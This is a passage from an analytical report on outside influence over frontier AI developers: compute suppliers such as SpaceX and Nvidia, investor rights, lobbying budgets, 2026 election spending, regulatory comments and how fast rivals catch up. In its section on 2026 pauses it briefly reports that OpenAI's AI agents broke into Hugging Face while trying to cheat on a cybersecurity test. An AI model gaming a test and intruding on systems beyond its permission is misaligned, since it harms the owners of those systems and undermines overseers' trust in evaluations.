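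Funding can also come with conditions. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Amazon has committed up to another $15 billion, also subject to conditions. A revenue target gives Anthropic a reason to release a product this quarter instead of testing it for another three months, though it doesn't determine what the company builds. The more Anthropic needs the money, the stronger that reason is. By Mowshowitz's reading of the October prospectus, it already had about $131 billion on hand before the listing.

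### Anthropic's lease from SpaceX

SpaceX has less money invested in Anthropic's success, and it has more reason to want Anthropic to fail because its subsidiary SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, makes a competing chatbot, Grok. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, called Claude "misanthropic and evil" in February 2026, but he rented a data centre to Anthropic three months later.

Anthropic urgently needed computing capacity, and its customers were running into usage limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for revenue and usage to grow tenfold in a year, but in the first quarter they grew at an annualized rate of 80 times, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). SpaceX could hand over Colossus 1 within a month because it was already built.

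SpaceX had reasons to rent out Colossus 1. Musk said that SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. If that is right, the site was worth more to Anthropic than to SpaceX for its work on Grok.

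Anthropic and SpaceX have changed the terms several times. In May, Musk described a 180-day lease that either side could then cancel with 90 days' notice, Gizmodo reported. "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's," he wrote. By October, Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on agreements running into 2029, and the monthly cost was due to rise from about $1.25 billion to $3.1 billion in December, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. Neither side can give notice on one agreement before January 2027, or on the other before March. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *Anthropic and SpaceX* that SpaceX could therefore take back the capacity under the first agreement by early April and under the second by the end of May.

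Anthropic will pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month, or about $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as it spent on all compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. It would be very difficult for Anthropic to replace that much capacity within 90 days. Anthropic expects to buy another $125–150 billion of computing on Google-designed chips, but the suppliers won't deliver it until 2028–2031.

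Musk also wrote that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". This condition was not in the press release. Fortune (2026) found it unclear whether it was in the contract, and Euronews (2026) reported no confirmation. The software developer Simon Willison assumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm, and called the condition a new supply chain risk for Anthropic.

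The wording of that clause will matter less from 2027, when SpaceX will be able to cancel for any reason with 90 days' notice. If Musk then objected to a planned model, Anthropic would have to take the objection seriously. Before the deal, he spent time with senior Anthropic staff to learn how they try to keep Claude good for humanity. There is no public sign that Anthropic changed Claude as a result, so the deal is evidence only that a supplier could influence a developer.

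Carrying out the threat would be expensive for SpaceX too. One customer accounted for 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, and an unnamed source told Bloomberg that the customer was Anthropic. After reports in November that Anthropic might stop renting after mid-2027, Musk replied that SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026). He would have reason to say so even if losing the customer worried him. Six days later he said that Anthropic would most likely want another 10 gigawatts, as IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* reported, but Anthropic has announced no such order.

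### Suppliers that depend on their customers

A supplier that builds for one large customer gives that customer power over it. OpenAI's extra $250 billion commitment gave Microsoft a reason to keep building data centres, but Microsoft will be left with unused buildings if OpenAI can't pay. CoreWeave is in a weaker position. According to AI Now, when CoreWeave prepared to list its shares in 2025, its accounts showed that it was heavily in debt and depended almost entirely on large technology companies such as Microsoft, with which it also competes.

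This dependence may grow. In an illustrative scenario from Epoch AI, OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute keeps growing a third faster than the world total. Their combined share would rise from 20% to 40% in about two and a half years and to roughly 80% within five. A cloud company would then have few other customers to turn to if either firm left.

Whether Anthropic or its computing suppliers have the stronger bargaining position depends largely on how scarce computing is. By May 2026 the price of renting chips had risen about 30% in the year, by Epoch AI's estimate, so a supplier that lost Anthropic could probably have found another customer. In a glut, Anthropic could demand lower prices, but its minimum commitments would limit what it could gain by threatening to leave.

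Those commitments also put pressure on Anthropic, even if no one threatens it. IBTimes UK reported that by November they came to about $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The payments are spread over many years, but Anthropic can meet them only if it sells far more AI than it does now, so a long voluntary pause would be very expensive. For an assessor interested in how fast companies develop transformative AI, this pressure may matter more than whether Amazon or SpaceX would cut Anthropic off.

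### Votes, licences and consent

Some suppliers also have formal rights over a developer. A board seat gives its holder a vote on major decisions and access to the information behind them. Voting shares let an investor help choose the directors. A model licence lets another company use the developer's models. A consent right lets a supplier block particular actions, such as a merger or a change of legal form.

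The size of a stake is a poor guide to these rights. Amazon and Google were together due to own 28.4% of Anthropic after its listing, slightly more than Microsoft's share of OpenAI in October 2025, but their shares carry no votes. Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The separate Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board, but Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if employees side with them.

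The size of Amazon's stake depends on whether one counts notes that Amazon could later convert into shares. Bloomberg left them out when it put the stake at roughly 9% in October. Converting all of them would have raised the stake to 23.8% at the listing, but Amazon chose not to waive a cap on its ownership.

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI hasn't given it control, because the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's board. Microsoft's licence is probably worth more to it than its votes, because the licence lets it put OpenAI's models into its own products until 2032, even if the two companies fall out. This gives Microsoft influence over how people use those models, but not over what OpenAI trains next. Microsoft gave up its strongest formal power, the ability to block OpenAI's conversion, in the 2025 settlement.

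The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, had the authority to examine these contracts. In January 2025 its staff published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, using information the commission had ordered the companies to provide. The staff found that the cloud companies had obtained substantial equity and rights to a share of revenue, along with some rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. The developers had to spend a large part of the money they received on the investor's cloud services. AI Now describes this circular spending as a way for Microsoft to recover its investment.

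The FTC staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder to switch cloud providers and could give the investors sensitive technical and business information that their rivals lacked. The staff didn't conclude that any of the partnerships was illegal. The study is better evidence of the contracts' terms than press reports are, but several of the contracts have changed since. Microsoft has lost both its exclusivity and its right of first refusal, so using the study to describe its rights today would overstate them.

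### Nvidia and the chip makers behind it

Nvidia has great power over who gets its chips but very little over what they train on them. SOMO put its share of the market for AI chips at 80–95%. Much of this strength comes from CUDA, the software programmers use to run their code on Nvidia's chips, because switching to another company's chips means rewriting some of that code. France's competition authority has said that Nvidia's dominance could allow it to fix prices, limit production and discriminate between customers, but the authority had brought no charges when SOMO wrote.

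While chips are scarce, Nvidia could credibly refuse to supply a customer, since someone else would buy the chips. It can change which companies are able to compete by choosing which customers to supply first. It has also invested in CoreWeave, a cloud company, so it has an interest in that company's success.

Nvidia can't take back a chip it has sold, whereas a cloud company can end a lease. Most developers rent their Nvidia chips from a cloud company, so Nvidia may have no contract with them at all. Nvidia also has little to gain from telling OpenAI what to train, because its profits depend on selling as many chips as possible to everyone. It does influence research indirectly, because researchers tend to prefer model designs that run well on the chips they have. But this affects all of Nvidia's customers at once and gives it no control over any one of them.

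Developers have also become somewhat less dependent on Nvidia. In 2025 SOMO judged that other companies' chips seemed to complement Nvidia's rather than replace them. That judgment already looks out of date for Anthropic, because Amazon's chips at one campus in Indiana probably provided more than a third of its computing power at the end of that year. But when Anthropic needed a lot of extra capacity within weeks, it rented Nvidia chips from SpaceX.

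Broadcom has gained a different kind of hold on Anthropic by lending to it. According to Rijo, $42 billion in notes cover the rent on Anthropic's chips, and the 9% interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. A lender owed that much has a strong reason to care about Anthropic's revenue, and might have a lot of influence if Anthropic struggled to repay.

A developer that switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's or Amazon's still depends on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the leading chips for all three. TSMC in turn depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines needed to print the most advanced designs. A halt at either company would delay almost every frontier developer outside China. But neither could easily put pressure on a single developer, because TSMC sells to chip designers and may not know whose models its chips will run.

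## Influence on laws, elections and public agreements

A government, unlike a supplier, can ban an AI company's product or require the company to get a licence before it trains a model. Companies spend money to influence these decisions, and assessors often rank companies by this spending because some of it is public. But a company can spend heavily and officials may still ignore it, and a company can get the law it wanted because voters wanted the same thing.

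### Money, access, agreement and cause

Assessments of political influence often treat four different things as one.

| What an assessor might measure | Method | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent | Disclosure records, such as lobbying reports and election filings | Assuming that a bigger budget means more influence |
| Access gained | Meeting logs, visitor records and guest lists | Assuming that a meeting changed someone's mind, and missing informal contact |
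| Outcomes that match the firm's wishes | Comparing the firm's stated positions with final texts | Crediting the firm with something that others also wanted |
| Outcomes the firm caused | Reconstructing the decision step by step from drafts, letters and interviews | Building a neat story from whichever documents happen to be public |

Suppose a company opposing a licensing bill spends $5 million on lobbying, its chief executive meets the committee chair, and the bill fails by 30 votes. The company got the result it wanted, but it may not have changed a single vote. If the bill instead fails by one vote, and the chair's emails show a change of mind after the meeting, the company probably caused the result.

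Money is much easier to measure than other forms of influence, at least in the United States. Congress has no public log comparable to the European Commission's record of its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists, so an assessor has to piece together who has access to legislators from guest lists and press reports.

### Lobbying budgets

US law requires companies to report their federal lobbying spending each quarter. Meta spent $26.3 million in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which cites Bloomberg. It also spent the most of any large technology company in the third quarter of 2026, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

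| Company | First quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.9 million |
| Alphabet | $4.1 million | Google usually spends over $3 million |
| Microsoft | $2.6 million | At least $2 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $2.1 million |
| Nvidia | $1.3 million | $2.2 million |
| OpenAI | $1.0 million | $1.5 million |

The first-quarter figures come from the campaign group Issue One, as reproduced by Tech Oversight. The third-quarter figures, apart from Meta's, come from UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*, which relays a report by The Verge. Apple also set a record that quarter, spending $3.1 million. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $3.17 million in the second quarter, and that Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia. Nvidia moved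 back ahead in the third quarter.

Estimates of one company's lobbying spending sometimes differ by more than the gap between two companies. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) put Google's first-quarter spending at $2.9 million, while Issue One reported $4.1 million for its parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet's other businesses may account for some of the difference.

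The third-quarter totals have a similar problem. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), gives about $7.5 million for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia combined, but the companies' own filings add up to $5.8 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to the companies' different accounting methods. Those methods make Nvidia hard to compare with the other two, but they don't obviously explain why two counts of the same filings differ. POGO may have added the fees that outside lobbying firms reported, which a company's own total normally already includes.

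Companies report the issues they lobbied on, but not how much they spent on each one. Apple's record quarter of lobbying covered tariffs and age checks in app stores as well as chip manufacturing. Meta has social networks to defend, so the $5.9 million it spent on lobbying is an upper limit on what it spent to influence AI policy.

Adding up budgets for "the AI industry" can also combine opposing efforts. Anthropic and Nvidia both lobbied on chip export controls in the third quarter, but Anthropic has argued for strict controls and Nvidia against them. Anthropic has also supported a group that campaigns for regulation. That is hard to reconcile with what Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

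Lobbying budgets are also tiny compared with these companies' other spending. Anthropic spent more than 4,000 times as much on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter as it did on federal lobbying. Any of the six companies could multiply its lobbying budget without much financial strain, so the budget is better evidence of how much a company currently wants from the federal government than of how much influence it could buy.

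Counts of lobbyists are slightly closer to a measure of access, although a company that hires a lobbyist may still not get a meeting. Issue One found that Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, about one for every 1.5 members of Congress. Thirty of them, from private lobbying firms, represented at least two of the six companies.

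### Corporate and personal money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of political groups fought over AI policy in the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light federal regulation. Public First, which started a few months later to oppose it, wants stricter rules. Both work largely through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

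Journalists often describe the contest as OpenAI against Anthropic, but much of the money came from individuals.

| Donor | Kind of money | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president | Personal | $25 million to Leading the Future in 2026 |
| Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI | Corporate | Leading the Future |
| Perplexity, an AI search company | Corporate | Leading the Future |
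| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | Personal | $1 million to Public First |
| Anthropic | Corporate | $40 million to a nonprofit linked to Public First, with a ban on using it in elections |
| Meta | Corporate | Its own super PACs, for state elections |

Brockman had planned to give Leading the Future another $25 million but withdrew after OpenAI employees strongly objected, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The employees evidently thought his personal donations reflected on the company. Even so, the money was his, not OpenAI's, and an assessor should record it separately. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a report by Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter limits on election spending, combines money from companies, executives and investors into a single total of more than $180 million.

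Elon Musk's spending shows how much this choice can change a ranking. He spent more than $445 million on the elections, NDTV Profit reported, several times as much as the two AI networks combined. Counting it all as SpaceXAI's influence would put that company far ahead of every other AI developer. But Musk has many political interests, and much of this money would probably have gone to Republicans even if he had never founded an AI company.

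Anthropic's donations are harder to classify. It gave $20 million to the nonprofit Public First Action in February 2026 and, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026), another $20 million in July. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* later reported that Anthropic had barred the group from using the first gift to influence federal elections, though many news organisations had assumed it would pay for election advertisements. Anthropic said the second gift couldn't be used to influence the election of any candidate at any level of government, according to NDTV's *AI Firm Anthropic Donates $20 Million To Support AI Regulation Lobbying*.

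The restricted money could still matter to elections. Tax rules stop a nonprofit of this kind from making election work its main activity, which lawyers usually interpret as keeping that work below half of its spending. If Public First Action spent Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it could spend nearly another $40 million from other donors on elections without breaking that rule. Transformer also argues that the mistaken press reports helped Public First look like a match for Leading the Future. If politicians believed that Anthropic's money backed the network, Anthropic may have had some influence over them without spending anything on their races.

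Meta acted more directly. The company set up and controlled its own super PACs for state politics, including the American Technology Excellence Project and a separate committee for California. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million through them. States had passed most of the country's AI rules, so money spent on a state legislature may buy more influence over AI law than the same amount spent on Congress.

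### The race in New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, a law that requires AI developers to be more open about safety. In 2026 he ran for Congress in a safe Democratic district in Manhattan, and Leading the Future, a group funded by the AI industry, spent more than $8 million against him. He lost the June primary to another Assembly member, Micah Lasher, by about 39% to 35%. This spending appeared to have defeated one of the industry's strongest critics.

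Bores's supporters spent more than Leading the Future, however. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* reported that super PACs favouring AI safety had put more than $19 million into the race, including more than $13 million from Public First's network. Lasher also had at least $10 million of support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Together with Leading the Future's spending, this gave Lasher's side about $18 million, so the two sides had roughly equal outside money.

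Bores's betting odds tripled during the campaign against him, so they don't suggest that it ruined his chances. When Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025, the prediction market Kalshi gave Bores a 10% chance of winning and Lasher 61%. On the day before the vote, it gave Bores 31% and Lasher 68%. Most of Bores's gain came from candidates other than Lasher.

These odds can't show how Bores would have done if Leading the Future had not campaigned against him. Its attacks gave him national publicity and persuaded his supporters to donate more. No poll separates the votes he may have lost because of the advertisements from those he may have gained because of the reaction to them. The district's retiring congressman and the state's governor had also endorsed Lasher, which would have made him the favourite anyway.

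The industry also did not clearly get a friendlier representative. In his victory speech, Lasher told the companies behind both networks, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". He had promised to support a national moratorium on building data centres, which could hurt AI companies more than the safety tests that Bores proposed.

Leading the Future may have cared more about frightening other politicians than about this seat. The crypto industry's super PAC, Fairshake, used the same method in 2024, spending more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost. To test whether the threat worked against AI regulation, an assessor would need to find legislators who dropped or weakened a bill after seeing what happened to Bores. The evidence from Brown's case is mixed. Many observers credit Fairshake with a more pro-crypto Congress, but Brown won a Senate seat again in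 November 2026.

### The November results

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates who ran for Congress, and 41 of them had won when NDTV Profit published its count, with two races still undecided. Public First backed 17 candidates, of whom 10 won. The difference in win rates (85% against 59%) mostly reflects which candidates the groups chose. Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats, who would have won without its help.

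Both networks stayed out of most close contests in November. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found from official records that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on the fight over Bores. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, Leading the Future thought money had more effect in primaries, where it could make candidates better known and shape their views on AI.

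White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) reports that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races decided. The super PACs spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. These figures are a poor measure of AI companies' failure, because Fairshake alone spent $166 million during the campaign and most of the AI networks' money went elsewhere.

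The most expensive defeat for a candidate backed by AI money was in South Carolina, where two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. But *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes a strong national swing to the Democrats, who also won in Texas. Graham might therefore have lost by more without the money. Several Republicans backed by the industry's opponents at Public First lost too, so it's difficult to blame the industry's message for these losses.

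Voters' hostility to AI may have mattered more than either network. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes some of the Democratic victories to anger about data centres. In exit polls, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. If politicians now fear voters more than they fear super PACs, the industry's spending will buy less influence than it would have in a year when voters were less hostile to AI.

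The strongest evidence that money changed a result is probably Valerie Foushee's primary in North Carolina. Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, narrowly beat a challenger after a Public First committee spent more than $1.6 million on her behalf. But Foushee was already an ally, so the money didn't have to change her opinions. Spending has been less reliable at winning new allies. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, Florida's next governor, who then endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

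Public First also helped to elect Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote major state AI laws in Colorado and California. But passing a federal law normally takes 60 votes in the Senate, the support of the House and a president who won't veto it, while blocking one takes only 41 senators. Leading the Future could therefore win fewer of the races it cares about and still get the outcome it prefers. Its success would mean that bills didn't pass, though many of them would have failed anyway.

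### What businesses tell regulators

After a legislature passes a law, government agencies often write the detailed rules. US agencies usually publish a proposal and invite comments, which they have to consider. AI companies know more about their models than officials do, so they could use this stage to overwhelm an agency with technical material that nobody else can check. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner called this "information capture".

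Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of it in 40 federal dockets about AI. A docket is the public file for a proposed rule or a request for information. They removed duplicates, very short comments and attachments, which left 2,664 of the original 13,698 comments. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and compared its output with 101 documents they had labelled by hand.

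The main statistical model estimates how many sources different kinds of commenters cite in comments of the same length. A business comment of typical length cites about four.

| Commenter | Citations compared with a business comment of equal length |
|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times |
| Civil society organisation | 2.3 times |
| Government body | 2.2 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times |
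| Individual | 0.6 times |

Businesses mostly cited websites, with 83% fewer citations to research articles. Universities cited research at about eight times the rate businesses did. Businesses were not unusually likely to cite their own work. Of the 38 organisations that made 55% of all self-citations, 13 were civil society groups and ten were businesses.

Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for information capture. That seems right for cited evidence, but the result is weaker than it looks because Wagner's theory is partly about volume, and comparing comments of equal length removes differences in volume. In Tran and colleagues' model, doubling the length of a comment multiplies its expected citations by about 2.4. A business comment twice as long as a university's would therefore contain about as many citations, and would take an official twice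 as long to read.

Citation counts may also be the wrong measure. A developer's most persuasive evidence could be its own unpublished test results, which it can describe without citing anything. In a survey that Tran and colleagues mention, former US Environmental Protection Agency officials said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Companies can also leave some of the citing to trade associations, which cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses.

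The study can't help to rank AI developers either, because its business category covers companies of every kind. It also doesn't measure influence. Many of the dockets haven't led to a regulation, so there is no final text to compare with the comments. Other research on federal rules suggests that a simple comparison could be misleading. Alexander Love found that agencies made no accompanying change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Agencies may acknowledge a company's comment mainly to protect the rule in court.

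### Tests for regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when rules serve the regulated industry rather than the public because the industry has shaped them. Research on AI policy has found many ways this could happen. In *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing in the policy process?* (2024), Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh start from the political scientist John Kingdon's theory that policies change when a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics come together. They argue that large technology companies now influence all three, and also control the technology that the policy is about. A company can thus help define what is dangerous about AI, propose the remedy, lobby for it and supply the tools to comply with it.

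Their argument gives assessors a good list of places to look, but a firm can be active at every stage without getting what it wants at any of them. Wei, Ezell and colleagues collected more direct evidence by interviewing 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described companies influencing which issues reach the agenda, 13 described advocacy such as lobbying, and 10 described influence over academic research. The experts worried most that regulatory capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favour some goals too heavily.

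These counts show how often experts mentioned a channel, not how much it changed policy. People who work on AI policy may see contacts that never appear in public records, but they may also overestimate the influence of the methods they see most often. Lobbying budgets capture almost none of the most commonly mentioned channel, agenda-setting, because a company can influence the agenda through a speech or a product launch.

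*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) makes the charge more strongly and sets out to map industry interference and government complicity. Tran and colleagues cite it for the argument that capture can work through how evidence is produced and framed, and for industry's advantage in influencing policy through the media. If that is right, companies' comments to regulators could be unimpressive because the companies had already influenced policy through evidence and the media.

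The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued that a rule matching an industry's wishes doesn't prove capture. In a chapter of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), he set out three things that a convincing case would need to do:

1. State what the public interest required, in terms that others could dispute.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry meant to cause the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused a substantial part of it.

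AI policy often fails to meet the first requirement of Carpenter's test because informed people disagree about what the public needs. Someone who thinks licensing would prevent disasters will see its absence as capture, while someone who thinks it would protect large companies from competition will see a licensing law as capture. The test is also demanding and could miss a well-hidden effort to influence policy, so it works better for checking an accusation than for clearing a company of suspicion.

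Campaign Legal Center's report doesn't apply such a test. It says that AI companies' donations to Trump's 2025 inauguration produced "clear 'returns'" in influence over policy. The donations came before favourable policies, but Trump had promised rapid AI development anyway. To show that the money mattered, an assessor would need to find a decision on which Trump changed his mind, or one that favoured donors over companies that gave nothing.

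### What the White House accord shows

Signing the accord of 29 September 2026 shows that a company had access to the president and that the White House valued its signature. Anthropic and OpenAI had barely lobbied in Washington a few years earlier, so their standing had risen considerably. Nvidia's signature suggests that officials saw the main chip supplier as part of the group that determines how safely AI develops.

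The order of the signatures or the number of executives present would add no further evidence of influence. A company can also have access without signing, as Microsoft did when it attended but did not sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty, so signing carried little risk.

Some of the terms match what the companies wanted. In the same quarter, OpenAI lobbied on safety oversight and on antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors. The accord relies on self-regulation, and antitrust protection would reduce the legal risk of the signatories' planned meetings on standards. This match is only weak evidence that the companies shaped the terms, since Trump may have preferred self-regulation anyway. Earlier drafts would help settle this, particularly if they showed that officials had proposed stricter terms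 and removed them after a company objected.

The accord did not give its signatories control over the rest of the government. Infobae reported that the Federal Trade Commission sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas about safety incidents and privacy.

### Comparing requests with a bill's text

State bills provide better evidence, because legislatures publish successive drafts. One possible example is California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. An early version would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would then have had a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage.

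Protection from lawsuits is valuable to developers, but that does not by itself show that the industry wrote the bill. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this kind of private oversight, backed it, and people can favour certification because they think government agencies are too slow to regulate AI. To connect the text to a particular company, an assessor would need a dated request from that company and a later draft that included what it requested.

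California's SB 1047 has a public record of both a company's requests and the later amendments. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024 to require developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. In July, Anthropic sent the legislature a public letter asking for specific changes, and Wiener amended the bill in August.

| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | The bill after the August amendments |
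|---|---|
| No enforcement before harm occurs | Penalties only after harm or where there was an imminent threat |
| No new state agency for frontier models | Agency removed, though a smaller board remained |
| No duty on cloud companies to check large customers | Duty kept |

Wiener said that the amendments addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry. His explanation, the timing and the close match in the details are strong evidence that Anthropic helped cause the changes. Other companies had made some of the same objections, so Anthropic was probably not the only cause. This influence was not necessarily capture. Removing early enforcement weakened the bill, but Anthropic argued that detailed rules would be premature while safety methods were still developing, and it accepted liability for actual harm.

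Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, and Newsom vetoed it in September. Anthropic had more visible influence over the text, but the other three companies got the result they wanted. This does not show that they caused the veto, because several members of Congress and many investors had also urged Newsom to reject the bill. His stated reason was that it targeted the most expensive models instead of the most dangerous uses.

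In September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic had endorsed it. OpenAI had sent Newsom a letter asking him to treat companies that met certain federal or European commitments as complying with state rules. The final law lets a state office accept federal standards in place of California's, but only for reporting incidents. OpenAI got a small part of what it had asked for, but it is unclear from the text alone whether its letter was the reason.

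## The difference a firm makes

OpenAI's letter influenced SB 53 only if the law would have been different without it. More generally, the counterfactual influence of a firm's action is the difference between what happens with the action and what would have happened without it.

A very large firm can make little difference. If a company with 500 million users launches an AI tutor in March, and a rival would have launched an equally good one in June, the company has brought AI tutoring forward by three months. A much smaller firm may change more by doing something its rivals weren't going to do, if they then copy it.

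A firm's lead over its rivals also limits how long it can delay public access to a given level of AI by withholding a model. Suppose the leading developer could release a model today but waits *h* months, and its closest rival needs *r* months to build one as good. If the rival releases as soon as it can, the public waits *h* or *r* months, whichever is shorter. A developer with a two-month lead that withholds a model for a year delays access by only two months, unless its example persuades the rival to wait too.

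### How quickly others catch up

Open-weight models provide a long public record of how fast other developers match the leaders. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on the WeirdML tests, found that it took more than a year for an open model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, to match GPT-4. OpenAI then released o1-preview, which reasons through a problem before answering, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a capable open reasoning model.

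Recent estimates of the lag depend on what is being tested.

| Measure | Average or estimated lag |
|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), earlier estimate | 3 months |
| ECI, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber capabilities, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The lower two figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. They cover narrower skills than ECI does, so the table doesn't show that open models are falling further behind.

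A four-month lag also understates how far open models trail the current best closed model. It means that the best open model scores about as well as the best closed model did four months earlier. Epoch AI puts the average gap to the current best closed model at 8 ECI points, which would take nearly seven months to close at the recent pace of 14 points a year. The two figures can differ because closed models improve in jumps. For example, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, level with a GPT-5.4 model released 3.4 months before it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60 by then.

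The leading closed developers are closer to each other. Dario Amodei says the American ones are usually only months apart, according to 爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026), a Chinese report. Anthropic's lead on one coding benchmark in November amounted to at most two months of progress. So any one of these firms looks replaceable within a few months in terms of general capability.

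These lags are still an imperfect guide to what would happen without the leader, because the followers could learn from it. Once OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked, DeepSeek knew the approach was worth trying. Without o1-preview, DeepSeek might have released R1 much later than it did. On the other hand, Google or Anthropic might have released a reasoning model before DeepSeek, in which case OpenAI's head start mattered less than the four-month lag suggests.

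### When developers paused in 2026

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the developers to players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, even though all might prefer that everyone slowed down. If that is right, a pause by one firm should not slow its rivals.

In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and Sam Altman said the breach forced the company to pause its model training. Anthropic did not pause, and finished training three new models between July and October. OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost much ground, since its GPT-6 Astra impressed customers in the same quarter. The pause was probably too short to show whether a rival would have overtaken OpenAI.

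Other delays that year are poor tests because the companies didn't choose them. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided it had similar capabilities. The government caused both delays, but someone looking only at the dates might conclude that OpenAI had followed Anthropic's example.

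The best test so far began on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pre-training of its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment first (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Anthropic is moving more than 100 staff from building models to safety and security work, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

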